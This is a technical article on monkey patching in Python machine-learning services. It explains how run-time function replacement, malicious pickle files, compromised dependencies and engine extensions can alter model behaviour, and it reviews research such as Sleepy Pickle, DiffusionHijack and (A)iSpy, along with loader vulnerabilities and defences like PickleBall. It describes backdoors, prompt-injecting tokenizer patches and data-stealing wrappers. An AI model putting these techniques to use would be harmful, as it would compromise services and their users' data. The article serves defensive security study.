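# Monkey patching of running Python libraries: code execution in machine-learning services and the limits of detection

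## How Python chooses which function to run, and what a monkey patch changes

A monkey patch replaces or adds a function, method or attribute in a program's memory while the program runs. It doesn't change the source file on disk. The term seems to come from "guerrilla patch", programmers' slang for a change made quietly at run time. "Guerrilla" became "gorilla", which sounds similar, and later "monkey". Programmers also use monkey patches in Ruby and JavaScript. In Python, the language of most machine-learning software, a monkey patch takes one line of code.

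Monkey patching is a security concern because many machine-learning services are Python programs that run for long periods, handle other people's data, and load files and packages from outside. Code that gets into such a service can replace a library function, and the service's existing calls will then run the replacement. Which calls are affected depends on how Python looks up the function.

### Names, modules and lookup

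A Python function is an object in memory, like a number or a list. A name such as `mean` is only a label for that object. The link between the two is called a binding, and a later assignment can bind the same name to a different object.

A module, usually the contents of one source file, is an object too. According to the Python documentation's *Data model*, a module keeps its names in a dictionary, a table that maps keys to values. Writing `m.x` amounts to looking up the key `"x"` in that table, and writing `m.x = 1` stores 1 under that key. Any code in the process that can access an ordinary module can change its table.

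Each time Python runs `statistics.mean(data)`, it takes the module object that `statistics` refers to, looks up `"mean"` in the module's dictionary, and calls whatever object it finds. The interpreter can speed up repeated lookups, but it still uses the name's current binding.

Different parts of a program also share one copy of each module. The Python documentation's *The import system* explains that an `import` statement searches for the module, then binds it to a name in the importing code. The search starts in `sys.modules`, a table of the modules that the process has already loaded. If the module is there, the import returns that object without running the file again. A web framework and a model library that both import `statistics` therefore share the same module object, and a change that either makes to the module's dictionary affects both.

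### A wrapper that counts calls

The `statistics` module in Python's standard library has a function, `mean`, that averages numbers. The following program replaces `mean` with a function that also counts how often it is called.

```python
import statistics
from statistics import mean        # a second binding, made early

original = statistics.mean
calls = 0

def counting_mean(data):
    global calls
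    calls += 1
    return original(data)

statistics.mean = counting_mean    # the monkey patch

statistics.mean([2, 4, 6])         # returns 4; calls is now 1
mean([2, 4, 6])                    # returns 4; calls is still 1
```

`counting_mean` is a wrapper, a replacement function that does something extra and usually calls the original. It returns the same averages as the original, so checking the results would not reveal the change. The patch itself is the single assignment near the end.

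The call on the last line is not counted because the second line, `from statistics import mean`, had already bound the real function to a name in the importing program's own dictionary. The patch changed the dictionary of `statistics`, not the importing program's. The variable `original` likewise keeps a reference to the real function, so the wrapper can still call it after the swap.

The rule in the Python documentation for *unittest.mock*, a standard testing tool, is to replace an object where the calling code looks it up, which may not be where it was defined. If module `b` has run `from a import SomeClass`, a tester who replaces `a.SomeClass` will see no effect on `b` and must replace `b.SomeClass` instead.

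### Which callers a patch reaches

The same reasoning settles the other cases. For a patch that rebinds `statistics.mean`:

| How the caller refers to the function | What runs after the patch |
|---|---|
| `import statistics`, then `statistics.mean(x)` | The wrapper, whether the import came before or after the patch |
| Code inside the `statistics` module that calls plain `mean(x)` | The wrapper, because a module's functions look up global names in the module's own dictionary |
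| `from statistics import mean`, executed before the patch | The original |
| `from statistics import mean`, executed after the patch | The wrapper, even if someone later restores `statistics.mean` |
| A reference stored earlier in a list, variable or other object | The original |

Code that patches a library therefore affects nearly every caller if it runs before the rest of the application has imported anything. If it runs an hour later, it misses each module that saved its own reference to the original function at startup.

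Python 3.15, which *What's new in Python 3.15* dates to October 2026, adds lazy imports, specified in *PEP 810* (a PEP, or Python Enhancement Proposal, is a numbered design document for the language). After `lazy from statistics import mean`, the name `mean` refers to a placeholder. On first use, Python loads the module if necessary, fetches the real object and replaces the placeholder with it. A patch that other code makes before that first use would therefore reach this caller, whereas an ordinary import on the same line would have kept the original function. Developers have to opt in, so existing programs behave as they did.

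A program can also change what a function does without rebinding its name. A function object refers to a code object, which contains the compiled instructions. Code objects are immutable, but the Python documentation lists the function's `__code__` attribute, which holds this reference, as writable. If a program assigns a different code object to `__code__`, the function remains the same object but behaves differently for all code that uses it, including code that imported it before the change. The third and fifth rows of the table then no longer apply. A defender therefore can't conclude that a function runs its original instructions just because its name still points to the original object. Functions written in C, such as `math.sin`, have no Python code object to replace, though a program can still rebind the name `sin` in the `math` module.

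Python uses a longer search to find methods, the functions that belong to a class of objects. When a service calls `model.predict(x)`, Python normally looks for `predict` in the object's own dictionary, then in the dictionary of its class, then in the classes from which that class inherits. Replacing `predict` on the class changes it for every object of the class, including those that already exist, unless an object or a subclass has its own `predict`. Replacing it on one object changes only that object, so a patch can alter the answers of one model without affecting another model of the same class in the same process.

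Python passes the object as the first argument to a function it finds on the class, but not to one stored on the single object, so replacements in the two places need slightly different definitions. For operations with special syntax, such as `x[i]`, Python looks only at the object's type, so a replacement on the single object has no effect.

### How long a patch lasts

These changes exist only in the memory of one process. The next process reads the library from disk and runs its code, which binds `mean` to the original function again. A restart therefore removes a monkey patch unless something reapplies it.

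Reloading the module inside the running process is a weaker remedy. According to the Python documentation, `importlib.reload()` reruns the module's code in the same module object. This would bind `statistics.mean` to a fresh copy of the original function, but a caller that had imported the wrapper by name would keep using it.

Many services run several worker processes. Processes do not share their Python objects, so a patch in one worker does not affect the others. However, if the operating system creates a worker by copying a parent process that is already patched, the new worker has the patch too. Creating workers by copying a parent is common on Linux.

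A patch returns after a restart only if something outside memory reapplies it. Three other kinds of tampering, often mentioned alongside monkey patching, leave different traces, and some of them can reapply a patch.

An intruder can edit the library's file. The edit lasts until someone restores the file, and it affects every process that loads the library in the meantime. Processes that had already loaded the library keep the version they loaded. Python stores compiled copies of source files, but by default it recompiles a file whose size or modification time has changed, so an ordinary edit still takes effect. Comparing the file with a known good copy will reveal the edit, but not a monkey patch.

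An intruder can also put a module with the same name earlier on the search path, the ordered list of places where Python looks for modules. Developers sometimes do this by accident. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) gives the example of a script called `random.py` that tries to import the standard library's `random` module. This method replaces no object in memory, because the genuine module never loads.

A startup hook is a file that Python processes automatically when an interpreter starts, before the application's own code. Python has had several of these for years, and its documentation lists them on the *site* page. Files ending in `.pth`, in the directories that hold installed packages, are meant to add directories to the search path, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. These lines run at every start, even if the program never uses the package they came with,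 unless the operator starts Python with the `-S` option. Python also tries to import a module called `sitecustomize`, which administrators use for local settings.

A startup hook is a good place to make a monkey patch, though it isn't one itself. Its code runs before the application's imports, so the patch also affects callers that would otherwise have kept the original function. Attackers have put startup hooks in compromised packages that AI services install.

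Python 3.15 begins to change this mechanism. It introduces `.start` files, in which a package names a function for Python to call at startup, and deprecates the `import` lines in `.pth` files. Those lines still run in 3.15, but Python is due to ignore them from version 3.18. When the Python Steering Council accepted *PEP 829*, which proposed these changes, it said they narrow one route for software supply-chain attacks but leave the broader threat model much as it was. That seems right, because a malicious package can still run code at startup by naming a function in a `.start` file, although the function must be in an importable module, where a reviewer can read it.

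### Ordinary uses

Most monkey patches are harmless, and many are useful. The standard use is in testing, where a programmer can test a billing function without charging a card by replacing the payment call for the length of the test. The tool in `unittest.mock` does this and restores the original when the test ends. The Python documentation warns that undoing a patch in the tool's manual mode "can be fiddlier than you might think", because an error during a test's setup can leave the replacement in place.

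Production systems also use monkey patches. The networking library gevent replaces parts of the standard library so that other tasks can run while one waits for the network. The Plone content-management project has distributed security fixes that replace faulty functions in memory, so site owners do not need a full upgrade. Some monitoring tools time a service's calls by wrapping its library functions.

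Malicious patches are harder to identify because even a healthy service may contain dozens of replaced functions. Replacement doesn't by itself prove that a patch is malicious, so an investigator needs to know which replacements belong there.

### Inside a serving process

A serving process is the running program that holds a model in memory and answers requests with it. When it starts, the interpreter runs any startup hooks and imports the libraries the service needs, typically a web framework and a machine-learning library such as PyTorch. The process then loads the model's configuration and its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, into memory. Loading a large model can take minutes. The process then waits for requests. For each one, it decodes the message, turns the text or image into numbers, runs the model, converts the output into something readable and sends the reply.

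This loop may run for days or weeks, and slow loading gives operators a reason not to restart it. A patch that a restart would remove may therefore stay active for a long time. After a single assignment, the patch runs on every later request that passes through the function. Network encryption does not protect the prompt at that point, because the code that prepares it for the model needs it in readable form, and a wrapper around that code receives the same arguments.

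The process handles users' prompts, their uploaded documents and the model's replies. It also holds the model's weights, which may be valuable, and usually credentials, such as a key to the storage from which it fetched the model and perhaps a database password or a token for another company's service. Operators often supply these credentials as environment variables, which are settings that the process receives when it starts and that any code inside it can read.

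The operating system runs each process under an account, whose privileges determine which files the process may open and what else it may do on the machine. To open a file, start another program or send data, the process makes a system call, which is a request to the core of the operating system, and the operating system checks the request against those privileges. A replacement function runs in the same process under the same account, so it has the same privileges as the rest of the service. It can query the customer database if the service can, but it cannot read a file that the service cannot read.

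Much of what a patch might do needs no system call. The counter in the example above only changes a number in memory, and a wrapper that altered the model's scores before returning them would do the same. Sending data out does require system calls, but the operating system attributes them to the same process that makes such calls all day. Dower describes the general difficulty: a network monitor may be able to report that something began listening on port 5678, but not the program state that led to it.

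Python has no security boundary between libraries running in the same process. Dower recounts that developers have tried many times to sandbox CPython, the standard interpreter, so that it could confine untrusted code, and that every attempt failed. They failed because normal programs need the same capabilities that a sandbox would have to remove. A minor helper package can therefore do anything that the application importing it can do.

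### What an attacker needs first

A monkey patch takes effect only if code in the process executes it or someone writes the equivalent change into the process's memory. An attacker must therefore already have a foothold, meaning the ability to run code in the process or write to its memory. Someone who can only send ordinary requests to a correctly written service cannot monkey patch it.

To monkey patch a running library, an attacker first needs a way to run code in its process. This could be a bug that lets a request execute code, a compromised package, a startup hook, or an account with permission to attach a debugger to the process. In machine learning, a model file can also provide a way in, largely because of a format called pickle.

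Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects. It converts them to a stream of bytes, and deserialization rebuilds them from that stream. PyTorch has long used pickle inside its saved model files. The stream contains instructions for rebuilding the objects as well as their values. These instructions can name a module and a function, and Python will import the module, fetch the function and, if instructed, run it with arguments from the stream. This makes it possible to reconstruct complicated objects, but it also lets an attacker create a file that runs any code they choose when it is loaded. The Python documentation's *pickle* page opens with a warning: "Only unpickle data you trust." It suggests JSON, a plain text format, as a safer choice for untrusted data, since reading JSON does not in itself allow code execution.

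Pickle saves an ordinary function as its name and the name of its module, without the code. If someone replaces a method on a model's class and then saves the model with pickle, the file does not contain the replacement's code. Once a process has applied the patch in the example, loading a pickle file that refers to `statistics.mean` will give it the wrapper, because Python looks up the name in the patched module.

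A monkey patch gives no new privileges to an attacker who can already run code in the process, which is a good reason to work on keeping attackers out before worrying about what they might replace. But a malicious model file may be able to run code only while it loads, before any user has sent a request. A patch made then puts the attacker's code in the path of every later request, without starting a new process or changing a library file. Sleepy Pickle, a 2024 demonstration by the security firm Trail of Bits, used the loading step to tamper with the model. Restarting the service may not be enough to remove a patch, because if the malicious file is still in storage, the service will load it again and the patch will return before the first request.

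## Laboratory demonstrations of altered model code

When Trail of Bits published Sleepy Pickle in June 2024, it was already well known that a malicious pickle file could run code on the computer that loaded it. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* points out that such code often achieves less than the attacker hopes, because it runs in an unfamiliar environment where sandboxing, restricted privileges and firewalls may prevent serious harm. Sleepy Pickle avoids this problem by attacking the model, which the code can reach even inside a tight sandbox.

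### A model file that alters the model

The attacker adds instructions to a pickle file that holds a working model. The file reaches the victim through, for example, a compromised supplier or a phishing message. When the service loads the file, the instructions run and change the model in memory. The service then answers requests with the altered model.

The instructions can monkey patch the model by replacing its methods. They can also change its weights, which alters the numbers the code works on but not the code itself.

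Trail of Bits demonstrated the weight change on GPT-2-XL, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They adapted a published technique for editing single facts in a language model, and used it to make GPT-2-XL output the claim that drinking bleach cures the flu while leaving its other knowledge intact. The added code can make up less than 0.1% of the file. It also checked the computer's time zone before acting, so the same file could run normally on a tester's machine and still alter the model on a customer's.

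The other two demonstrations replaced the function that produces the model's answers. In the first, a wrapper recorded the private data that users submitted. When someone later sent a document containing a secret word, the model's reply included everything the wrapper had collected. The attacker could therefore retrieve the data as an ordinary user of the application, and a firewall would detect only a normal reply. In the second, the wrapper added malicious links to summaries of web pages.

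These were proofs of concept, and Trail of Bits gave no success rates. GPT-2-XL is very small by current standards, and editing a fact in a much larger model might be harder. The model's age matters less for the two wrappers, since they handle its input and output text.

The file on disk contains the original weights plus some instructions, which run during loading and change the model in memory. Comparing only the weights in the file with the publisher's would show no difference. Trail of Bits concluded that a static comparison cannot detect the changes to the model, and that the attack leaves no trace on disk. However, the malicious file is itself on disk, and comparing the whole file with the publisher's copy would reveal the extra bytes. That check can miss the attack if it covers only model files, because a pickle file that contains no model can alter a model that the same process loads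 from a separate, unmodified file.

Saving the altered model again normally drops a replaced method, but *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (Trail of Bits, 2024) describes a variant that also replaced the save function, so that later versions contained the attack too. Altered weights persist without this step because they are ordinary numbers, saved with the rest of the model.

Trail of Bits advised using models only from trusted organisations and moving to SafeTensors, a format that stores numbers and no executable instructions. But David Brauchler of the security firm NCC Group pointed out in Dark Reading's *'Sleepy Pickle' Exploit Subtly Poisons ML Models* that a file without code can still contain a model trained to misbehave.

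### A dependency that replaces other packages' functions

Attackers can get code into a service through the packages it installs as well as through the model file. In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) assumed that an attacker had contributed code to one of these packages. They counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Hugging Face's `transformers` library, compared with 14 for `requests`, a common web library. They also assumed that the victim was fairly careful and watched for suspicious system calls and unexpected network traffic.

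When the service imports the compromised package, the package rebinds names in other libraries. Gao and colleagues gave several examples. A replacement for an image model's inference function returned the attacker's chosen answer whenever a few pixels had particular values. A replacement for the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers for a language model, added instructions to the prompt after it had passed the service's input checks. Another replacement interfered with a defence against model theft that looks for queries where the model's top two answers have nearly equal scores. The defence uses a library function to measure the gap between the scores, and the replacement made the gap look wider without changing the predicted answer.

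None of these replacements needs to open a file or a network connection, so the careful victim's monitors would detect little. But Gao and colleagues presented short illustrative programs, with no measurements on a working service. A caller that had already imported the function by name would keep the original, so their claim that such a change takes effect regardless of import order is too strong.

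As a defence, they proposed searching every dependency's source code for attempts to overwrite another package's variables, and having security engineers review the matches. They reasoned that packages rarely modify each other. This assumption may be optimistic for services that use gevent or monitoring tools, where reviewers would have to sort through many legitimate patches.

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a replaced function on Stable Diffusion, a family of models that make an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. With a common method of removing the noise, the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole image. The researchers replaced the library function that supplies the noise with one that always returned noise of their choosing.

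The tests covered Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and XL, with 100 trials per condition. Image similarity was scored on a scale where 1 means identical. When the attacker knew the prompt in advance, every trial scored 1.00. Without the patch, repeated runs of the same prompt averaged about 0.18 for the two older models and 0.40 for XL. The model files were unchanged throughout. The attacker had much less control when the prompt was unknown, with similarity of only 0.22 to 0.28.

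You et al. call the attack "inherently undetectable", but they mean undetectable by audits of the weights and by filters on prompts and images. They did not test whether inspecting the process's memory would reveal the replaced function. A user might also notice the attack, because the same prompt would keep producing exactly the same picture.

Their defence was to generate the noise with a quantum device and pass it directly to the image pipeline, after which similarity fell back to its normal level. Passing the noise in directly probably matters more than the quantum device, because the pipeline no longer calls the replaced function. You et al. suggest the operating system's random numbers as a cheaper source. An attacker with code in the same process could presumably also replace the function that passes the numbers in.

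### Malicious code below Python

In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) put the malicious code in the execution engine, the software that carries out a model's calculations on a particular chip. They used Microsoft's ONNX Runtime and NVIDIA's TensorRT, which both accept extensions from outside developers, partly because no engine can ship with support for every kind of chip. Extensions work directly on tensors, the arrays of numbers inside a model, because copying tensors across a protective boundary would remove much of the speed that people install extensions to gain.

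In the threat model, the attacker publishes a malicious extension or compromises an existing one, and the victim installs it to make a model run faster. The victim's training script, model and compiler contain no malicious code. The extension runs with the user's ordinary privileges. The two main attacks also involve an outside partner who shares a prearranged secret with the extension. Like anyone else, the partner can add data to a public dataset, download the finished model or send it queries.

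What an extension can access depends on the engine. During training, an ONNX Runtime extension can read and change both the model's weights and the pending updates to them. A TensorRT plugin runs only during inference and receives only the inputs it has declared.

One of the main attacks in (A)iSpy planted a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Planting a backdoor usually takes many poisoned training examples, but here the partner contributed only one, an image with a faint hidden signal. The extension detected the signal during training, repeatedly fed the image back in and increased its effect on the weights.

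Rahaman and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on three standard datasets and tried two kinds of trigger. With one poisoned image and no extension, the trigger worked at most 3.2% of the time. With the extension, it worked between 92.0% and 97.7% of the time, averaged over three runs. (The paper's introduction gives "over 97%" for all three datasets, which its own results don't support.)

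The other main attack stole the settings used to train a language model, such as the learning rate and the batch size. Finding good values may take weeks of computing time. The extension read the settings as training ran and hid them in tiny adjustments to the finished weights. The partner recovered them without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset, and the adjustments barely affected the models' performance. A second version hid the settings in the model's replies to nine harmless-looking questions and also worked every time.

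The stolen message was only 14 bits long, which is enough to pick each setting from a list agreed beforehand but far less than a whole model would require. The paper may also overstate the value of the settings, because it compares them with settings drawn at random from the same list, and a competent engineer would usually do better than random choice.

Most of these experiments first ran as Python scripts. Rahaman and colleagues then built the attacks into ONNX Runtime and got the same backdoor results to the decimal place, because both versions started from the same saved models and used the same data and random seeds. The match shows that the attack works inside a production engine, but it isn't an independent measurement of how effective the attack is.

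The attacks on finished models are more relevant to a serving process. The extension checks the inputs and, when one matches a target, changes the model's scores after they are calculated but before the service receives them. In tests that targeted one group of images, more than 99% of that group received the attacker's label, while accuracy on other images fell by at most 0.7%. The model's weights were clean, so examining the model file would not have revealed the attack.

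(A)iSpy works without monkey patching, because the service already calls the engine for every calculation. It rebinds no Python name, so an investigator who checked every Python function in the process would find nothing out of place. Monkey patching is therefore only one way for a malicious library to abuse its position, and a service that prevented it would still be trusting every native library it loads. Package signatures identify an extension's publisher, but they don't show what the extension does to the tensors.

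Rahaman and colleagues call for controls on what extensions do after loading. Operators should check which extensions are present and disable interfaces they don't use. A trusted layer could then limit each extension to the data its job requires, record its changes to the calculation, and repeat a sample of steps on a separate engine and compare the results. Nobody has built such a layer yet, and it would be difficult because legitimate extensions also rewrite calculations and two engines can differ slightly without any tampering. A simpler detector, which used summary statistics of the model's activity and timing, performed no better than chance.

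### Does a patch give the attacker anything new?

A standard objection to work of this kind is that all of these attackers could already run code in the victim's process, so it's not obvious what they gained by changing a function.

Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2024) explains the objection well. It discusses a reported vulnerability in a Windows library that would let an attacker run code of their choice by altering a function pointer in the library's memory. The demonstration began by opening the victim's process with full access. An attacker with that access can already run code in the process without altering the pointer.

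This is correct about privileges, and it applies equally to Python. But an attacker also cares about when the code runs, what data it can easily reach and who is likely to notice.

Timing is probably the most important of these, because a patch made at startup also runs later, when there is data to steal. Criminals have used monkey patches for this reason. *Monkey-Patched PyPI Packages Use Transitive Dependencies to Steal Solana Private Keys* (Boychenko, 2025) describes malware that ran as soon as a program imported it, before the cryptocurrency keys it was meant to steal existed. It replaced the functions that create keys and copied each new key while still returning a valid one to the program. The six packages involved had more than 25,900 downloads, though that figure doesn't measure the number of victims. They were cryptocurrency tools, not AI services.

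The malware might instead have left a background task running to search memory for keys, but that is clumsier than using a wrapper, which receives the data as an argument, already decrypted, when the program uses it. Gao and colleagues make this point about services that send each prompt to a separate safety checker. Encryption protects the request on the network, but code that replaces the sending function can read and change the prompt before it is encrypted.

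The patch also stays in place after the code that made it finishes, until the process ends. An attacker who can write to the disk has more durable options, such as a startup hook. But an attacker who can only exploit a single file load, in a container that can't save changes, may have no better option than a patch.

The last advantage is concealment. The operating system attributes whatever the replacement does to the serving process, and a developer reading the service's own code sees an ordinary call to a familiar library. In Sleepy Pickle's data theft, the stolen text left in a normal reply. The concealment is weaker if the replacement contacts an unfamiliar address, since a firewall that permits only known destinations would block the connection. Rahaman and colleagues kept their extension from opening network connections because such defences check for them.

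The objection still holds in several situations. The ability to monkey patch is not in itself a vulnerability in Python or PyTorch, and a bug report that starts with code already running in the process omits the part that needs fixing. An attacker who only wants the service's passwords can read them at once and leave. Someone with administrator rights can replace the whole service. Microsoft's *Reporting on what you could do once you get to the other side* (2020) describes an exploit that already required those rights: "You got from administrator to… administrator." A patch is most useful to an attacker who has brief or limited access to a process that will later handle something valuable.

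### How common such attacks are

These experiments can't show how often anyone does this to a real AI service. In each, the researchers either installed the malicious component themselves or assumed it was already there. The 92% to 98% success rates for (A)iSpy's backdoor measure how often a trigger works once a victim has installed the extension, trained a model with it and included the poisoned image, not how many victims would do so. The experiments also can't show what attackers prefer, and stealing a password during installation is much easier than altering a model's answers.

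Collections of real malicious files are a better source, though they also have gaps. *PickleBall* (2025), a study of safer ways to load models, gathered 82 malicious models and pickle programs from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It describes the set as a "best-effort collection" that doesn't cover every kind of malicious behaviour. Two scanners had identified the files, so the set leaves out anything that neither scanner recognised.

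## Surveys of shared models and trials of safer loaders

Many models on Hugging Face can't run without Python code that their authors publish beside the weights. For example, a model with a new kind of layer needs code that defines the layer because the standard libraries don't contain it yet. That code runs in the process that loads the model, so it can rebind any function the process uses.

### Repositories that need their own code

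In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted such models on five hubs. They included a repository if it had a tag for custom code or contained files whose names loading libraries look for, such as `hubconf.py` or anything beginning with `modeling_`. They included everything on OpenMMLab because it has its own loading library.

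| Hub | Share needing custom code | Count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMMLab | 100% | all 16 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | all 26 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 of 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 of 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 of 2,107,935 |

These shares are only a rough guide to how often loading a model runs its author's code. Siddiq and colleagues didn't load the models, and one of the file names they searched for, `__init__.py`, is common in Python projects, so some of these repositories may load without their custom code. The shares could also be too low, because they give an abandoned experiment the same weight as a famous model. The paper's example of a model with custom code is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025.

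Transformers, Hugging Face's main loading library, needs the user's permission to run Python code from a model's repository. If the user grants it by turning on a setting called `trust_remote_code`, the library downloads and imports the repository's Python files, which run with the same privileges as the rest of the process. PyTorch Hub has a similar setting, `trust_repo`. Neither setting restricts the code to building the model. Unless the user pins a particular revision, the permission also covers whatever code the repository contains at the next download.

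Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online discussions of the two settings and found that many users mistakenly thought `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to load metadata.

The hubs offered little protection as of October 2025. Hugging Face was the only one with documented automatic scanning of uploads, and OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions by hand. No hub had a comprehensive sandbox for custom code.

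Siddiq and colleagues also searched the code that could run during loading, and found a lot of careless programming but no clear evidence of malware. Bandit, a tool that looks for insecure code, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its warnings there concerned `assert`, an ordinary debugging statement. YARA, which looks for malware signatures, matched files in 7.0% of the Hugging Face repositories, and 83% of those matches were to a marker for a 3D graphics format.

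### When the trust setting fails

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should keep a repository's code out of the process. In 2026 researchers reported several flaws that let it in anyway.

In some cases the repository could override the user's choice. When Transformers 5.2.0 loaded the image-matching model LightGlue, it took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's configuration file, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Another flaw, which affected ordinary language models, let a single configuration field name a second repository, and Transformers would fetch and run code from it without a warning. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* traces this flaw to versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x on machines with the optional `kernels` package. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026),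 a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw in March 2026.

vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, had a flaw that suits monkey patching especially well. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010*, it could run a repository's code during startup even with the setting off, from version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0. A patch made then would be in place before the first request. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* describes a related flaw, in which two of vLLM's model files simply passed `trust_remote_code=True` whatever the user had chosen.

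Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, checked a repository for custom code in one step and loaded the code in a later one. An attacker who changed the repository between the two steps could get code past the check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that Zafran Security, which found the flaw, measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds. Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, moved the checks to the step that loads the code, which is a better place for them because any route to the code has to pass through that step.

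### Function names in configuration files

A model can also cause code execution without supplying any Python files. In January 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described such flaws in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, a general framework for building models; Salesforce's Uni2TS, a forecasting library; and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL.

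All three libraries read settings from a model's metadata and passed them to Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. Hydra's `instantiate` function takes the name of a class and creates an object of that class. It also accepts the name of any Python function and calls it with arguments from the metadata. An attacker could therefore name a function that executes code, and the library would run it while loading the model.

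NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2, Salesforce deployed its fix for Uni2TS on 31 July 2025, and FlexTok's developers updated their code in June 2025. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws. It also found that Hugging Face models relied on more than a hundred different Python libraries, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way, so the same mistake may well exist in other libraries.

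NeMo now checks the function's name, then looks up the object and checks its class or the module it really comes from. Checking the name alone doesn't work because a module's dictionary contains references to whatever the module has imported, so a dangerous function can have a second name that starts with a trusted library's name.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports similar faults in two loaders that advertised protection. Keras, a deep-learning library, and Skops, which saves models from the scikit-learn library, both describe a model's structure in JSON, a text format. Their loaders turned names in that text into Python functions and called them. The researchers found six flaws across the two loaders that allowed code execution. One took no ingenuity to exploit, because Keras ignored `safe_mode=True` without warning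 when a user loaded a file in its older HDF5 format. Keras 3.11.3 fixed this.

### Pickle files and PyTorch's restricted loader

*PickleBall* found that about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle models in March 2025. Users downloaded those repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month.

The number of pickle files that anyone loaded was probably much smaller. About 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered the model in safetensors, and many of those users may never have used the pickle version. Repositories with only pickle models accounted for just over 400 million. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool produced 95.7% of the moves to safetensors and that 98.7% of repositories kept their old PyTorch files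 afterwards, which helps to explain why so many repositories offer both formats.

To counter malicious pickle files, PyTorch provides its own restricted loader, enabled with `weights_only=True`. It interprets the pickle instructions but allows only a short list of functions and types. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the notice announcing that this would be the default from version 2.6, mentions an incident in which an intern at ByteDance attacked training on a large cluster by putting malicious code into saved models.

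The restricted loader blocks some legitimate models because its list of allowed functions and classes is short. *PickleBall* was able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories, reading the files' instructions without loading them. In 219 of the 1,426 (15.4%), at least one model used a function or class that the loader doesn't allow by default. That percentage applies to popular pickle-only repositories, not to all repositories with pickle files.

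Even a modest failure rate can lead a library's developers to turn off the protection for all their users. Models from Flair, a text-analysis library, need functions that aren't on PyTorch's allowlist, so Flair's developers disabled the restriction in their loading code. Flair's ordinary loading function therefore uses unrestricted pickle, whatever PyTorch's default is.

The restricted loader has also had a serious bug. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* reports that before PyTorch 2.10.0, a malicious file could corrupt the process's memory during a restricted load and possibly run code as a result. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), the official record, includes an assessment from the end of January 2026 that listed no exploitation.

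### PickleBall's allowlist for each library

PickleBall is a loader designed to accept more legitimate models than PyTorch's list does, without letting files call arbitrary functions. It relies on a library's source code to show roughly what its models need. For example, a Flair model should contain Flair's classes and the types of data those classes hold, but not a function that runs shell commands.

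The analysis starts with a queue containing the class of model that the library's loading function returns. For each class in the queue, PickleBall checks for a method called `__reduce__`, which specifies a function that pickle must call to rebuild the object. If the class has this method, PickleBall adds the function to two lists, one of things a file may import and one of things it may call, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue. Otherwise, it adds the class to the import list only, and adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue. The analysis ends when the queue is empty. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library and needs repeating only when the library changes.

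A modified version of Python's pickle module then enforces the two lists. If a file tries to import something that isn't listed, the loader substitutes a stub, a dummy object that raises an error when used. A model can therefore still work despite some gaps in the analysis, since many saved models contain leftover training records that aren't needed to run them. The stubs also block one kind of monkey patch, in which a malicious file stores a forbidden function as one of the model's methods so that the service will later call it. Under PickleBall, the service calls a stub instead, which raises an error.

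The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and 252 benign models from 16 libraries. PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader both blocked all 84 malicious files, but PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models, compared with 157 for PyTorch's loader. PickleBall added a median of 1.75% to unpickling time.

PickleBall loaded every model from 11 of the 16 libraries. Two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO accounted for 44 of the 51 failures, mostly because their files refer to the same classes by inconsistent names. A company that doesn't use YOLO might see a rejection rate far below the overall 20%. Two of the other failures involved models from the speech library MeloTTS that loaded normally and then opened another pickle file while running. A service that restricts pickle only during startup would miss that second file.

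*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, November 2026) gives the same figures for PickleBall in its comparison, 84 blocked and 51 of 252 rejected. Ali and Case used PickleBall's own collection of files and don't list PickleBall among the tools they ran, so they probably took its results from the original paper rather than retesting it.

Examination showed that many of the malicious files were feeble. Sixteen only printed text, and one contained no payload. PickleBall blocked these, as intended, because they used functions that were not on its lists of permitted ones. But its perfect score on the malicious files is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who studies the lists and builds an attack from what they permit.

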